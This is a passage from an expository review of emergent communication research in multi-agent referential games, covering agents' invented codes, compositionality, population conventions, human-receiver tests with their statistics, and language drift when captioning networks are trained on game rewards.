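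Bouchacourt and Baroni concluded that the agents compared low-level properties of the images and did not capture concepts at all. The noise test shows that the code could work without concepts, but it does not prove that concepts played no part when the agents saw photographs. A g that happened to be high for animals and low for tools would still rank one noise vector above another. The agents from the first game also scored 72% when sender and receiver saw different photographs, so whatever they compared must have varied less within a kind of object than between kinds. The safest reading is that the code had a weak connection to human categories, which the purity figures also suggest.

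### Longer messages and a channel that carries more feedback

*Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) made the game harder. The receiver had to find the target among 128 photographs, and the sender saw only the target, so it could not compare the target with a distractor. But the sender could use a sequence of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000.

That allows about 10⁵⁶ messages of full length. REINFORCE learns only from the messages the program happens to draw, so it is slow when there are this many to try. Most neural networks learn instead by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error to calculate how a small change in each weight would change that error. But drawing a symbol interrupts the calculation, because a slight change in a probability usually leaves the symbol unchanged and occasionally replaces it with a completely different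 one.

Havrylov and Titov got round the interruption with a technique called the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator. For each symbol k with probability p_k, the program draws a random number g_k from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and computes

w_k = exp((log p_k + g_k)/τ) / Σ exp((log p_i + g_i)/τ).

The results are positive numbers that add up to 1, and they give each symbol's share in a blend. Symbol k gets the largest share with probability exactly p_k, so picking the symbol with the largest share is equivalent to drawing one according to these probabilities. The temperature τ controls how evenly the shares are spread. The receiver gets only the symbol with the largest share, but the backward calculation treats the blend as what was sent. Because the blend changes smoothly with the weights, the sender gets an approximate direction for improving each symbol's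 probability, whereas REINFORCE would give it only a score for the message it sent. Training was also easy when the sender sent the blend itself, but success then dropped by up to 20% when the agents had to use real symbols.

With this method, the agents found the target 95.65% of the time, compared with less than 1% for random guessing. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates and did better only when messages were limited to one symbol.

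The longer messages had some order. Havrylov and Titov looked at a small sample from a sender whose messages could contain at most five symbols. Messages that began with symbol 5747 were used for pictures of animals, and those that began with 5747, 5747, 7125 were used for a particular type of bear. The same symbol in the third position did not correspond to any obvious category, so a reader would have to learn what a symbol meant in each position. Many different messages could also describe the same content.

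It is unclear how much of this order came from playing the game, because the vision network had learned to classify objects from human labels before the game began. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* tested this by varying the vision network in the same game, and found that the codes carried the most information about objects when the network had been trained on human labels. Without that training, a sender could win by sending a short string calculated from fine detail in the image. These strings became unreliable when the researchers cropped, rotated and recoloured the two agents' images separately. Agents whose vision networks were trained from scratch then developed codes with about as much information about objects as the codes of agents with the pretrained network.

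Hiding the distractors also does not force the sender to describe the object fully. In *Focus on What's Informative and Ignore What's not*, Dessí, Crepaldi and colleagues (2019) used artificial objects with five features, each with four possible values, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible objects. The sender had 1,100 symbols, enough to name every object, but used about 50 and still reached 98.6% success against a single distractor. The symbols mainly reflected three of the five features in each run, and those three differed between runs.

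The agents could neglect the other two features because few distractors fit the same message as the target, which is also why 31 messages were enough for 363 concepts in the 2018 experiments. If a message gave exact values for three features, a random distractor would match it in only one round out of 64 on average. Guessing in those rounds, the pair would still win 99.2% of games.

### Codes that cannot describe anything new

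Some of the artificial languages in Kirby's experiments developed labels with meaningful parts. In such a compositional code, the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts, as "red square" follows from "red" and "square". Researchers often look for this structure with topographic similarity, which measures whether similar meanings have similar messages.

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested whether such parts would develop by themselves. Their 64 objects combined four colours, four shapes and four line styles. One agent saw an object, and the other had to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. It had two rounds to do so, each with a one-symbol question and a one-symbol answer. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

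| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Correct on training objects | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4, with no memory of the first question | 100% | 74.4% |

Guessing both attributes would succeed 6.25% of the time. The test appears to have been small, since the percentages correspond to 20, 30 and 58 correct answers out of 78, the total that 13 new objects and six possible tasks would produce.

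When each agent had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. For example, 14 followed by 31 meant a red, filled triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. These pairs worked like entries in a codebook, so the agents had no agreed pair for an object they had not seen.

The agents used the first question to indicate which two attributes the task required. The two answers together then identified one of the 16 possible combinations of values, and the second answer had no meaning without the first. With three question symbols and 12 answer symbols, the agents could instead have used one question for each attribute and one answer for each value.

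Kottur and colleagues obtained a compositional code only when they limited the answering agent to four symbols and erased its memory between questions. Each answer could then depend only on the object and the question just asked. Question Y came to mean "what shape?" and question X "what colour?", so the answer 1 meant triangle after Y and blue after X. A person given the meanings of the three questions and their 12 answers could read this code, but could not have worked it out from the symbols alone.

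Compositional codes are rare among the codes that win. Suppose a sender names each of the 64 objects with three symbols, each chosen from the same four. There are 4³ = 64 such messages, so there are 64!, or about 10⁸⁹, ways to give every object its own name. Only 3! × (4!)³ = 82,944 of them use one position for colour, one for shape and one for style. If every object appears in training, all 64! codes earn the same reward, though training does not pick among them at random.

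### Conventions in populations of agents

Studies of human communities had linked larger groups to more systematic languages, so researchers tried training larger groups of agents. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* reports that simulations with neural agents did not reproduce the effect of group size. In *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023) found that this was partly because receivers adapted to the particular senders they played with.

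Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, showed that two agents can succeed without sharing an interpretation. Their agents took turns as sender and receiver and chose signals using tables of past rewards, not neural networks. Suppose agent A sends "x" in state 1, and agent B responds with the right action. When they swap roles, B may send "x" in state 2, and A may respond with the right action for state 2. They can then win every round even though "x" means something different depending on who sends it. A third agent who plays with both will receive "x" in both states and cannot always respond correctly. Pairs with this mismatch did fail to coordinate with newcomers. Shared interpretations were assured only when at least three agents learned together and all played with one another.

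Toquebiau and colleagues applied a similar idea to neural networks. Every agent in their populations both sends and receives, using the same weights for both roles. After each round, the program reveals the target if the receiver chose wrongly. The receiver also learns to imitate the sender, becoming more likely to use the same symbol for the same target. The receiver therefore gets much more feedback than the 1 or 0 given in the 2017 work.

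They measured "conventionality", the probability that two randomly chosen agents would send the same symbol for the same target in the same scene. The figures below are for ten agents and scenes with two candidates.

| Population | Success | Conventionality |
|---|---|---|
| All agents send and receive, with imitation | 99.6% | 94.1% |
| All agents send and receive, without imitation | 99.1% | 53.8% |
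| Half only send and half only receive | 97.9% | 1.6% |

In the last population, each sender had its own code and the receivers had learned them all. Nothing encouraged the senders to agree, because no sender had to interpret another's messages. When Toquebiau and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with imitation, conventionality stayed at about 92%. In a separate colour experiment, a newcomer needed about 10,000 rounds to learn the code of a population trained without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 when imitation was strongest. Agents built on large language models can also converge. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), five such agents settled on one invented word for each of five unfamiliar objects within 200 rounds.

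Neural agents can now develop a code that a whole population shares and that another network can learn quickly, but the symbols need not match human concepts. In the two-candidate scenes, about four symbols accounted for 95% of all messages, so a sender must have used each one for many different objects. With ten faces to choose from, agents needed about 36 symbols, which corresponded to combinations of attributes. One symbol tended to go with young, smiling, blond people, and another with grey-haired men.

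Bingham still describes the gap between agents' codes and human language as an open research problem, and *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) notes that interpreting such codes takes a lot of manual analysis. The newcomers that learned the shared codes so quickly also had the same network design as the rest of the population, whereas a person would start with a different way of representing pictures.

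## Testing a code with a human receiver

A newly added network can learn a population's code in a few thousand rounds, but most people wouldn't play that many. So researchers testing whether people can read a code usually have a person act as the receiver without learning the code first. This human-receiver test produces a single percentage, and its meaning depends on choices the researchers make before anyone plays.

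### The procedure

The usual version has five steps.

1. The researchers stop training the sender, so that its code no longer changes.
2. They run the sender on new rounds and record each message with its target and distractors.
3. They show a person one message and its candidates, without marking the target.
4. The person picks a candidate.
5. The researchers repeat this with many messages and several people, and calculate the share of correct choices.

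Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, used human receivers to test senders that had learned some English from photo captions. Each sender described 1,000 photographs, and students tried to pick each one out of ten. The students did not know which sender had written a description, and they never had the same sender twice in a row. Otherwise they might have got used to a sender's habits, such as always calling cats "onions", and done well with descriptions that would mislead a newcomer.

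### Choices that change the score

The number of distractors affects the receiver's accuracy even when people understand a message perfectly. Suppose a message fits one picture in five, and the receiver chooses at random among the pictures that fit. The receiver finds the target 90% of the time with one random distractor, but only 45% of the time with nine.

Similar distractors also make the game harder. In *Colors in Context* (Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017), pairs of people used text chat to identify one of three colour patches. Receivers were right 97% of the time when all the colours were far apart, 90% when one distractor was close to the target, and 83% when all three were close together. But pictures that look alike to a network may be easy for people to tell apart. *Continual adaptation for efficient machine communication* (2019) used a model's vision network to assemble sets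 of photographs that the model would confuse, and 54 pairs of people still identified nearly all the targets.

People can learn the code during the test if they are told after each choice whether they were right. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues had each person play 20-round games with the same four pictures, and revealed the target after every guess. A score averaged over such a game combines what people understood immediately with what they learned later. Researchers can distinguish the two by separately reporting the score for each picture's first appearance.

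A person can also be the sender, as in 400 of the games that Gupta and colleagues ran. This tests whether the network understands English, but a network that does may still send messages that people can't follow. This setup doesn't work for a code that networks invented from nothing, because the person would not know what to send.

Researchers also have to decide which rounds and players to leave out. *The division of labor in communication* (2018), an experiment on how people refer to partly hidden objects, recruited 200 pairs and kept 116. A server failure had stopped 58 pairs from finishing. The researchers dropped another 24 under preregistered rules, for reasons such as confusion or repeated mistakes on filler items, and two more because they included non-native speakers of English. Filler items are a good basis for exclusion because they can reveal careless players without selecting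 for success on the rounds being tested.

Gupta and colleagues used a riskier filter on the human-written descriptions. They gave each description to five other people and dropped it unless at least four of the five games had the same result. This removes descriptions that work only some of the time. If every description had a 70% chance of success, those that passed the filter would have a success rate of about 83% in those five games. They also filtered the descriptions by their similarity to the original captions. The human senders may therefore look clearer than they were, which would make the networks look worse by comparison.

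Players who drop out can have a similar effect. Vaduguru and colleagues recruited 74 people for photograph games with a human sender, enough for 37 pairs, but got only 30 complete games. With a model as sender, 65 people played two games each and completed 126 of a possible 130. Both players have to stay to the end of a game between two people, so the pairs who finished may have been more patient or more successful than average.

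How researchers display a symbol can by itself decide the result. An English word gives people a clue that a numbered symbol doesn't, and an invented word may do so too. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o describe made-up flags, either in plain descriptions of up to five words or in one word of a compact language it had devised. Fifteen people who knew none of the invented vocabulary tried to find each flag among ten. They succeeded 85% of the time with the plain descriptions and 43% of the time with the single words.

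Many words in these compact languages were blends of English ones. In another game, for example, GPT-4o used "Trianglora" for a triangle with a sunburst, and an English speaker could guess at least the triangle. The invented words alone also cannot explain the drop from 85% to 43%, because those messages were shorter as well. Some researchers avoid the question of how to display messages by having agents draw sketches.

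### The two-picture test

In the test by Lazaridou and colleagues, people saw English words because the researchers had also trained the sender to name the objects in labelled photographs. Training switched at random between this task and the game, with half the time spent on each. Each of the sender's 100 symbols was matched to one of 100 object names. Both tasks used the same embeddings, so learning what a dolphin looks like could change which symbol the sender chose in the game.

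The naming lessons had some effect on how the sender played. In 632 pairs of photographs, the sender had been learning the target's name. It sent that name in 47% of these pairs, compared with 1% by chance. In the other 53%, it sent a different word although the right one was available, and the agents still won every game.

For the human test, Lazaridou and colleagues kept the naming lessons but trained the agents on different pictures. These came from ReferItGame, a collection of photographs in which people had described marked regions as part of a game. The researchers cut out the regions and paired them at random. The agents again reached perfect success, and this time the sender used all 100 symbols.

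The researchers then randomly picked three pairs for each symbol from those where the sender had used that symbol and the trained receiver had found the target. Two symbols had only two such pairs, so the total was 298. Workers on CrowdFlower, a website for small paid tasks, saw the two pictures and the English word and chose the picture that seemed more related to the word. Each pair received ten ratings, and 68% of the choices were correct.

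People sometimes chose the right picture even when the sender's word named nothing in it. The sender used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people chose correctly. It used "fence" for a patch of land, and eight out of ten did. Lazaridou and colleagues compared this to metonymy, in which a speaker refers to a thing by the name of something connected with it. A simpler explanation is that photographs labelled "dolphin" usually show a lot of water, so the network's representation of a dolphin probably partly represented the sea. People instead relied on knowing that dolphins live in the sea.

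### What the 68% shows

The words were seldom ordinary names for what the pictures showed. The researchers found one of the 100 taught words in the ReferItGame players' descriptions of the regions for only 25 of the 298 pairs, or 8%. Even if people got all 25 of those pairs right, they must have got about 65% of the others right to reach 68% overall. So people could use at least some of the indirect hints. But the 8% may understate how often a taught object was in view, because a player could have called a dog "puppy" or described it only by its position.

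Since the English words came from the naming lessons, the result does not show that people can read a code that networks developed on their own. The test also did not compare the agents with a network that had learned to name pictures but had never played the game. Such a network could send whichever of the 100 words best fitted the target, and people might have done as well or better with its words. Lazaridou and colleagues claimed only that the naming lessons gave the agents some common ground with people, and the result supports that claim.

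Keeping only the pairs that the trained receiver solved can raise people's scores, since messages that fail with that receiver may also be harder for people to understand. This probably made little difference here because the agents hardly ever failed, but it would matter more with weaker agents. If a trained receiver solved only 80% of pairs, and people scored 68% on those and guessed on the rest, their score on all pairs would be 64%.

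Choosing three pairs per symbol may have had a larger effect, because it gave rarely used symbols the same weight as common ones. The 68% is therefore an average over the vocabulary, and people might do better or worse if they saw messages in the proportions that the sender sends them.

The wording of the task could also have affected the score. The workers judged which picture was more related to a word, which is not quite the same as working out what a partner means. If both pictures showed water, someone who knew the word was a hint might ask which one a partner would be more likely to call "dolphin". The survey question did not encourage this reasoning.

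### Correcting for chance

A success rate of 68% would be remarkable with ten candidates but is modest with two. The chance-corrected score puts both on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

corrected score = (success − chance) / (1 − chance).

Corrected for guessing, accuracy on the two-picture test is (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36. If people either knew the answer or guessed blindly, they would have known it in 36% of cases and guessed in the other 64%. Half of those guesses would have been right, which adds 32 points and gives the observed 68%.

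The correction changes how some of the results compare:

| Test | Candidates | People's success | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazaridou and colleagues, one English word from a network | 2 | 68% | 0.36 |
| Carmeli and colleagues, one word of a compact language from GPT-4o | 10 | 43% | 0.37 |
| Carmeli and colleagues, up to five words of plain English from GPT-4o | 10 | 85% | 0.83 |
| Monroe and colleagues, three similar colours, human sender | 3 | 83% | 0.75 |
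| Hawkins and colleagues, tangrams on the first pass, human sender, silent receiver | 12 | 77% | 0.75 |

After correction for guessing, the 68% and the 43% are almost equal, but that does not show that people understood the two kinds of message equally well. The vague message that fits one picture in five has a corrected score of 0.80 with two candidates and 0.38 with ten, even though the receiver understands it perfectly both times. The formula corrects for lucky guesses but not for the greater precision a message needs when there are more pictures to rule out. The 0.37 with ten candidates is therefore probably the better result.

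The corrected score also makes it easy to adjust for careless players. If a tenth of the choices are random clicks, the corrected score falls by a tenth. An observed 0.36 would then correspond to 0.40 among the choices people made with some attention.

### Three reference points

Researchers need to compare people's scores with chance, the score of a trained or artificial receiver, and the scores people get when another person is the sender.

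Researchers can calculate chance from the number of candidates, but they can also measure it by shuffling the words among the pairs and giving the survey to new people. If these people also scored well above 50%, they would be using something other than the words to identify the targets. For example, the targets might stand out more than their distractors.

The score between agents shows whether the messages contain enough information for anyone to find the target. In the two-picture test it was 100% because the researchers had removed every failure. In the flag game, GPT-4o as receiver found 71% of the flags from its own one-word messages without having seen the vocabulary, against 43% for people. Three other models found between 24% and 48%. Carmeli and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o either was better at the task in general or was better at decoding a sender like itself. If they had tested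 only one of the weaker models, people would have looked about as good as the machines.

The human-human baseline is the score with a human sender. Gupta and colleagues measured it in 400 games and treated it as an upper bound, although a very good artificial sender could do better than an average person. Neither the two-picture test nor the flag experiment had a human sender. If a person choosing hints from the same 100 words had led people to the right picture in only 75% of the two-picture rounds, the network's 68% would be impressive, and the word list would account for most of the errors.

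### Repeated judgements are not independent

The two-picture test produced about 2,980 ratings, but they contain less information than 2,980 independent tests would, because ratings of the same pair or by the same person are correlated. If one picture in a pair is much more striking, all ten people may choose it whatever the word is. A person who clicks without looking does so on every pair they rate.

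The effect on the margin of error can be large. If a group of ratings always agreed, the whole group would count as one observation. These are the standard errors that would follow for a score of 68%:

| What counts as one observation | Observations | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rating | 2,980 | 0.9 points | 66% to 70% |
| Each pair of pictures | 298 | 2.7 points | 63% to 73% |
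| Each word | 100 | 4.7 points | 59% to 77% |

The true uncertainty lies somewhere between the first row and the last. Even the widest interval excludes 50%, so people did better than guessing with these words, but it would be unwise to treat 68% as much different from 65% or 72%.

Researchers can estimate the right position between these extremes from the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for testing language models, gives a formula for ratings that fall into groups, or clusters:

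SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ).

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of ratings, s_ic is rating i in cluster c (1 if correct, 0 if not), and s̄ is the average rating. The sum multiplies each rating's difference from the average by that of every other rating in its cluster, then adds the products. The ten correct ratings for "dolphin" give 90 products of 0.32 × 0.32, which total about 9.2 and increase the error. A pair with seven right and three wrong contributes about −2. If most pairs are like "dolphin", the clustered error will be much larger than the ordinary one.

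This formula handles one kind of cluster at a time, but each rating belongs to both a person and a word. A mixed-effects model can handle both by treating people and words as random effects, meaning samples from larger populations. Lazaridou and colleagues used a mixed-effects logistic regression to predict each choice from the true target and found a highly significant relationship (z = 16.75).

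A random intercept for each word allows for the possibility that the word makes people lean towards one side or the other. But words are more likely to differ in how much they help, and allowing for this requires a random slope. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, argue from simulations that results generalise best when the model includes every random effect that the design justifies. Lazaridou and colleagues list random effects for people and words, but mention no slopes and list no effect for the individual pairs. Treating all the ratings as independent would give a z of roughly 19, not far above their 16.75, so their model made only a small allowance for clustering. Their value may be too high, although the last row of the table suggests that the conclusion would still hold.

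The danger is greater when researchers compare several senders using a few people. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found this when they re-examined their own study of eight language models that summarised sentences in emojis. Three people had rated every model on 290 sentences, giving 6,960 judgements. In the usual analysis, 19 of the 28 comparisons between models showed significant differences. When they treated the three raters as a sample of possible raters, none did. Leaving out one rater could move a model from third place to first, and leaving out another could move it to last.

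Sadab and Sakhawat calculated that three raters could never produce a reliable ranking, however many sentences they judged, and that 27 raters would be enough for the study's 290 sentences. Rating emojis depends more on taste than picking a target does, so a referential game may need fewer people. But the same calculation applies, and the 15 people in the flag experiment are too few to support strong conclusions from the gap between their 43% and the models' average of 47%.

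The trained sender is also a sample, because another training run with different starting weights can produce a different code or fail altogether. Ten thousand ratings of one sender's messages would give a precise score for that sender but almost no information about how much the next one would differ. To claim that a training method produces readable codes, researchers have to train several senders with it and test each one on people.

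## Keeping agents' messages close to natural language

People could use the hints in the two-picture test because the sender had also been learning to name photographs. Researchers have since started with a network that already writes captions in English, then trained it to win the game. People can read its messages before this training. Experiments with human receivers have found that the training can make the messages more helpful, but can also turn the English into something only another network can follow.

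### Combining captions with the game

A captioning network learns from pictures that people have described. It learns what people tend to say about a picture, but not which details would distinguish it from a similar one. The game rewards exactly that. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, combined the two by training the sender to minimise

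L = λ_f · [−r · log p(m)] + λ_s · [−log p(c)].

Here m is the message sent, r is 1 if the receiver picks the target and −1 if it doesn't, c is a caption a person wrote for the target, and p is the probability the sender's network gives to a message or caption. The weights λ_f and λ_s set how much each term counts.

The game term makes successful messages more likely and failed ones less likely, whether or not they are English. The caption term makes human captions more likely, even if they would not help a receiver.

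Another method is to train on captions first and then on the game, with a penalty for moving away from the original captioner. The penalty is a small number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ p(w) log(p(w)/p₀(w)),

where p(w) is the probability the sender now gives to the next word w, and p₀(w) is the probability the original captioner gave it. Suppose the captioner would have used "punk" at some point in a sentence once in 10,000 times, and the game raises this to half the time without changing the proportions among the other words. D is then about 3.9. If β is 0.02, the penalty is 0.08, which is worth paying if "punk" reliably earns a reward of 1.

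### Three kinds of language drift

Language drift occurs when an agent's words move away from their ordinary form or meaning as the agent trains to succeed at a task. Lazaridou and colleagues distinguished three kinds, using cartoon scenes of two children called Mike and Jenny.

Structural drift affects grammar. After training on the game without a KL penalty, one sender described a campsite with "it is camping camping" and kept repeating "camping". Semantic drift affects how well the words match the picture. Another sender wrote "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground, and seemed to use "tree" for the ground in general. That sender could only choose among captions from an unchanged captioning network, so the captioner may have made the original mistake and the game merely favoured it.

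Pragmatic drift can occur even when a message is grammatical and true, so checking the grammar or comparing the caption with the target can miss it. In one round the sender's message was "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, so a person could only guess. The trained receiver still chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, such as a yellow hat, or even to signal a difference in pixel brightness.

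### Human receivers in the 2020 experiments

The human test used pairs of similar scenes, with 400 choices for each sender. Guessing would give 50%.

| How the sender learned or chose its messages | Success with the receiver it trained with | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Game only, with invented symbols | 98% | 50% |
| Captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then the game, no KL penalty | 82% | 62% |
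| Captions, then the game, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and game together, λ_s = 0.1 | 94% | 71% |
| Captions and game together, λ_s = 1 | 90% | 69% |
| Captioner left unchanged, game used to choose among its captions | 83% | 86% |

Networks communicated almost perfectly with the invented code, but it was useless to people. Adding the game to caption training also raised success between networks, but people did worse unless the captioner was left unchanged. With more weight on the caption term, the messages scored as much more like English under a language model, but people did no better (71% and 69%, a difference within the margin of error).

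Differences between test sessions could account for part of the drop from 78% to 69%. Lazaridou and colleagues mixed messages from several senders to stop people adapting to one sender's habits, but they tested the captioner and the retrained senders in separate sessions.

The sender in the last row chose from 20 captions of the target written by the captioner. A separately trained component scored each caption by multiplying the captioner's probability for it by the estimated chance that a receiver would pick the target. For example, "Mike has a hat" might have a probability of 0.5 but give the receiver only a 50% chance of picking the target, for a score of 0.25. "Jenny is holding a ball" might have a probability of only 0.3 but give the receiver a 90% chance, for a score of 0.27, so the sender would use it. Unlike the captioner, this sender also saw the distractor, so its 86% reflects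 extra information as well as protection from drift.

Pragmatic drift occurred even when the messages were in perfect English. In another test, the sender could only choose among captions people had written for the target. When training on the game changed only how the sender chose, the trained receiver succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When it also changed both agents' vision networks, the receiver rose to 96% and people fell to 88%. If each figure rests on 400 choices, people's four-point drop is close to what chance could produce, but the widening gap between the receiver and people fits the "Mike has a hat" example.

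One remedy is to stop the receiver from learning along with the sender. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a receiver on well-chosen human captions, fixed its weights, and used it to reward four of the senders. People's success rose from 69% to 75% with the KL-penalised sender and from 81% to 86% with a sender that chose among captions, but changed little with the other two. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) says that a fixed listener largely prevents semantic drift, but warns that a sender can still learn to exploit oddities in the listener's responses.

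### Keeping "child" from becoming "punk"

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured drift in a translation game. One network translated a French caption into English, and another translated that English into German. Both had learned to translate before the game began. The reward depended on the probability the second network gave the correct German sentence, so the English could change freely as long as it helped to produce the German.

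One pair of networks began to use "punk" for "child". The first network wrote "punk" 15 times in the 35 test sentences where the correct English contained "child". The second network still translated the word correctly into German as "Kind", because it had learned the new meaning.

To counter drift, Lee and colleagues added two terms to the first network's reward:

R = log p(German | English) + β_LM · log p(English) + β_G · log p(image | English).

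The middle term comes from a language model and favours English that reads normally. By itself it would allow any fluent sentence. The researchers give the example of a sender that means "2 elephants and 1 lion" but says "democracy is a political system". The last term, called grounding, comes from a network that matches captions to images, and it favours English that fits the picture.

They measured each translation with BLEU, a score out of 100 for how many word sequences it shares with a reference translation.

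| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the English-to-German network trained | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both trained, no added terms | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| With the language-model term | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| With the language-model and grounding terms | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Training only the second network produced 6.1 of the 8.2 points of improvement in German, so most of the gain did not require any drift. Letting the English change freely added about two more points in German but lowered the English score by 15 points. With both extra terms, the German improved further and most of the English was preserved. When the language model was trained on image captions instead of encyclopaedia articles, the English score recovered to 26.2.

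So the restrictions on the English helped with the task in this experiment, possibly by reducing the enormous number of possible messages the first network had to search. But no people took part, and BLEU would not detect pragmatic drift or measure whether someone could act on the English.

### Practising with many partners

Gupta and colleagues used a growing population of partners to keep senders from developing habits that suit only one receiver. They trained a sender and a receiver on 5,000 captioned photographs and then repeated four steps.

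1. Store copies of the current sender and receiver.
2. Train a "meta-sender" with all the stored receivers and a "meta-receiver" with all the stored senders. Meta-learning adjusts their weights so that a little further training with any one partner works well.
3. Have the ordinary sender and receiver play with these meta-agents, which pushes them towards new behaviour.
4. Train the ordinary agents on the human captions again to pull them back towards English.

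The meta-agents had a final round of training on the captions before the tests. In this case the game improved the English, as the meta-sender's captions then scored 29.3 on BLEU, compared with 24.2 for a sender trained on the same 5,000 captions without the game. Across five separate training runs, meta-senders did nearly as well with meta-receivers from other runs as with those from their own.

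In the human experiment, 45 students played both as senders and as receivers. Gupta and colleagues published the accuracies as bar charts without the numbers, so their results support a ranking but no exact percentages:

| Sender | Receiver | Result in the photograph game |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Person | The meta-sender did better than the senders from rival methods |
| Person | Network | The meta-receiver did better than the receivers from rival methods |
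| Person | Person | The researchers' upper bound, and the meta-agents came closest to it |

The ranking was the same in a second game, in which senders described English sentences in German. The gap between the networks and the human pairs is hard to interpret because the human descriptions were filtered.

The amount of human language also mattered. When only 2,000 captions were available, agents trained on the game alone, with no English, had the highest success with each other, but their BLEU score was about zero.

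### Did people prefer machine captions to human ones?

*Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2023) reported that people identified images better from a game-trained network's captions than from human captions. The sender was ClipCap, an existing captioning network, and the receiver was CLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches an image. CLIP's weights stayed fixed. For each caption, CLIP compared the target with 99 random distractors, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the target. Training used no KL penalty and no caption term.

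The researchers then showed people 500 sets of ten similar images, with one caption each time. Guessing would give 10%.

| Source of the caption | People's success |
|---|---|
| ClipCap before the game | 36.2% |
| Human caption | 42.8% |
| ClipCap after the game | 47.6% |

The 11.4-point improvement over the original ClipCap is convincing, since it is nearly four times the standard error of the difference if one person judged each caption. The 4.8-point lead over the human captions could be chance, since it is only about one and a half times the standard error, although using the same image sets for all the captions may have made the comparison somewhat more precise.

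The human captions were also a weak standard. They came from alt-text, the descriptions that websites attach to images, and nobody had written them to distinguish one image from nine others. For one image, the human caption was "digital art selected for the #", while the trained network wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". The dataset's creators had replaced the names of people and places with general terms. The result supports the claim that game training can produce more useful captions than alt-text, but it does not show that the network described images better than a person trying to help would.

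In the 2020 experiments, by contrast, people chose the target 97% of the time when another person had picked a caption to distinguish it from a similar scene, and 81% of the time when the caption was drawn at random from the target's human-written captions. Whoever wrote a caption may not have had the similar scene in mind, and that alone can make a human caption look poor.

Dessì and colleagues found that the game had made ClipCap's captions less like alt-text and more focused on visible detail. The adjectives most typical of the human captions included "new", "other" and "musical", while those most typical of the trained network included "red", "green" and "blue". On CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, ClipCap's score fell from 87 to 55 on the alt-text dataset but rose from 37 to 53 on COCO, a collection of photographs with purpose-written descriptions. Captions can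 therefore become better for readers while becoming less similar to one set of human captions.

### A test with a current vision-language model

In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) started with Molmo, a vision-language model that can already describe an object in a photograph in fluent English. People heard each description and clicked on the object they thought it described. A description counted as successful if at least two of three people clicked inside a box around the target.

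One sender's training reward depended only on whether another copy of Molmo pointed to the right object. Others learned from a model trained to predict where a person would look after each word. All the senders were trained with a KL penalty (β = 0.02).

| Sender | Success with people | Words per description | Seconds to find the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo before the game | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
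| Rewarded for success only | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| Rewarded if the predicted gaze reached the target at any point | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Rewarded as the predicted gaze moved closer to the target | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Person | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

Training for success alone made the descriptions clearly more useful, but also longer, because the reward did not penalize length and long descriptions do not tire a machine listener. The gaze rewards shortened the descriptions. The paper's abstract mentions an 80.0% success rate and a four-word average together, but no single sender achieved both. People's descriptions were still shorter and clearer. Vaduguru and colleagues penalize the sender directly for length to encourage short conventions.

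One sender in the experiment also showed a mild form of pragmatic drift. Wright and Suhr rewarded it, without using the gaze model, for bringing Molmo's guesses closer to the target with each word. Its descriptions averaged 4.4 words and did well with a different machine listener, but people found the target 73.9% of the time, slightly less often than before training.

### When the game helps people

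Experiments with human receivers support both the claim that game training makes messages less readable and the claim that it makes them more useful. The experiments used different kinds of receivers and allowed different parts of the sender to change.

| Experiment | Receiver during training | What changed in the sender | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazaridou and colleagues | Learned along with the sender | The captioner, with a KL penalty | 78% | 69% |
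| Lazaridou and colleagues | Fixed | The captioner, with a KL penalty | 78% | 75% |
| Lazaridou and colleagues | Learned along with the sender | Only the choice among captions | 78% | 86% |
| Dessì and colleagues | Fixed | The captioner, no penalty | 36% | 48% |
| Wright and Suhr | Fixed | The model, with a KL penalty | 75% | 86% |

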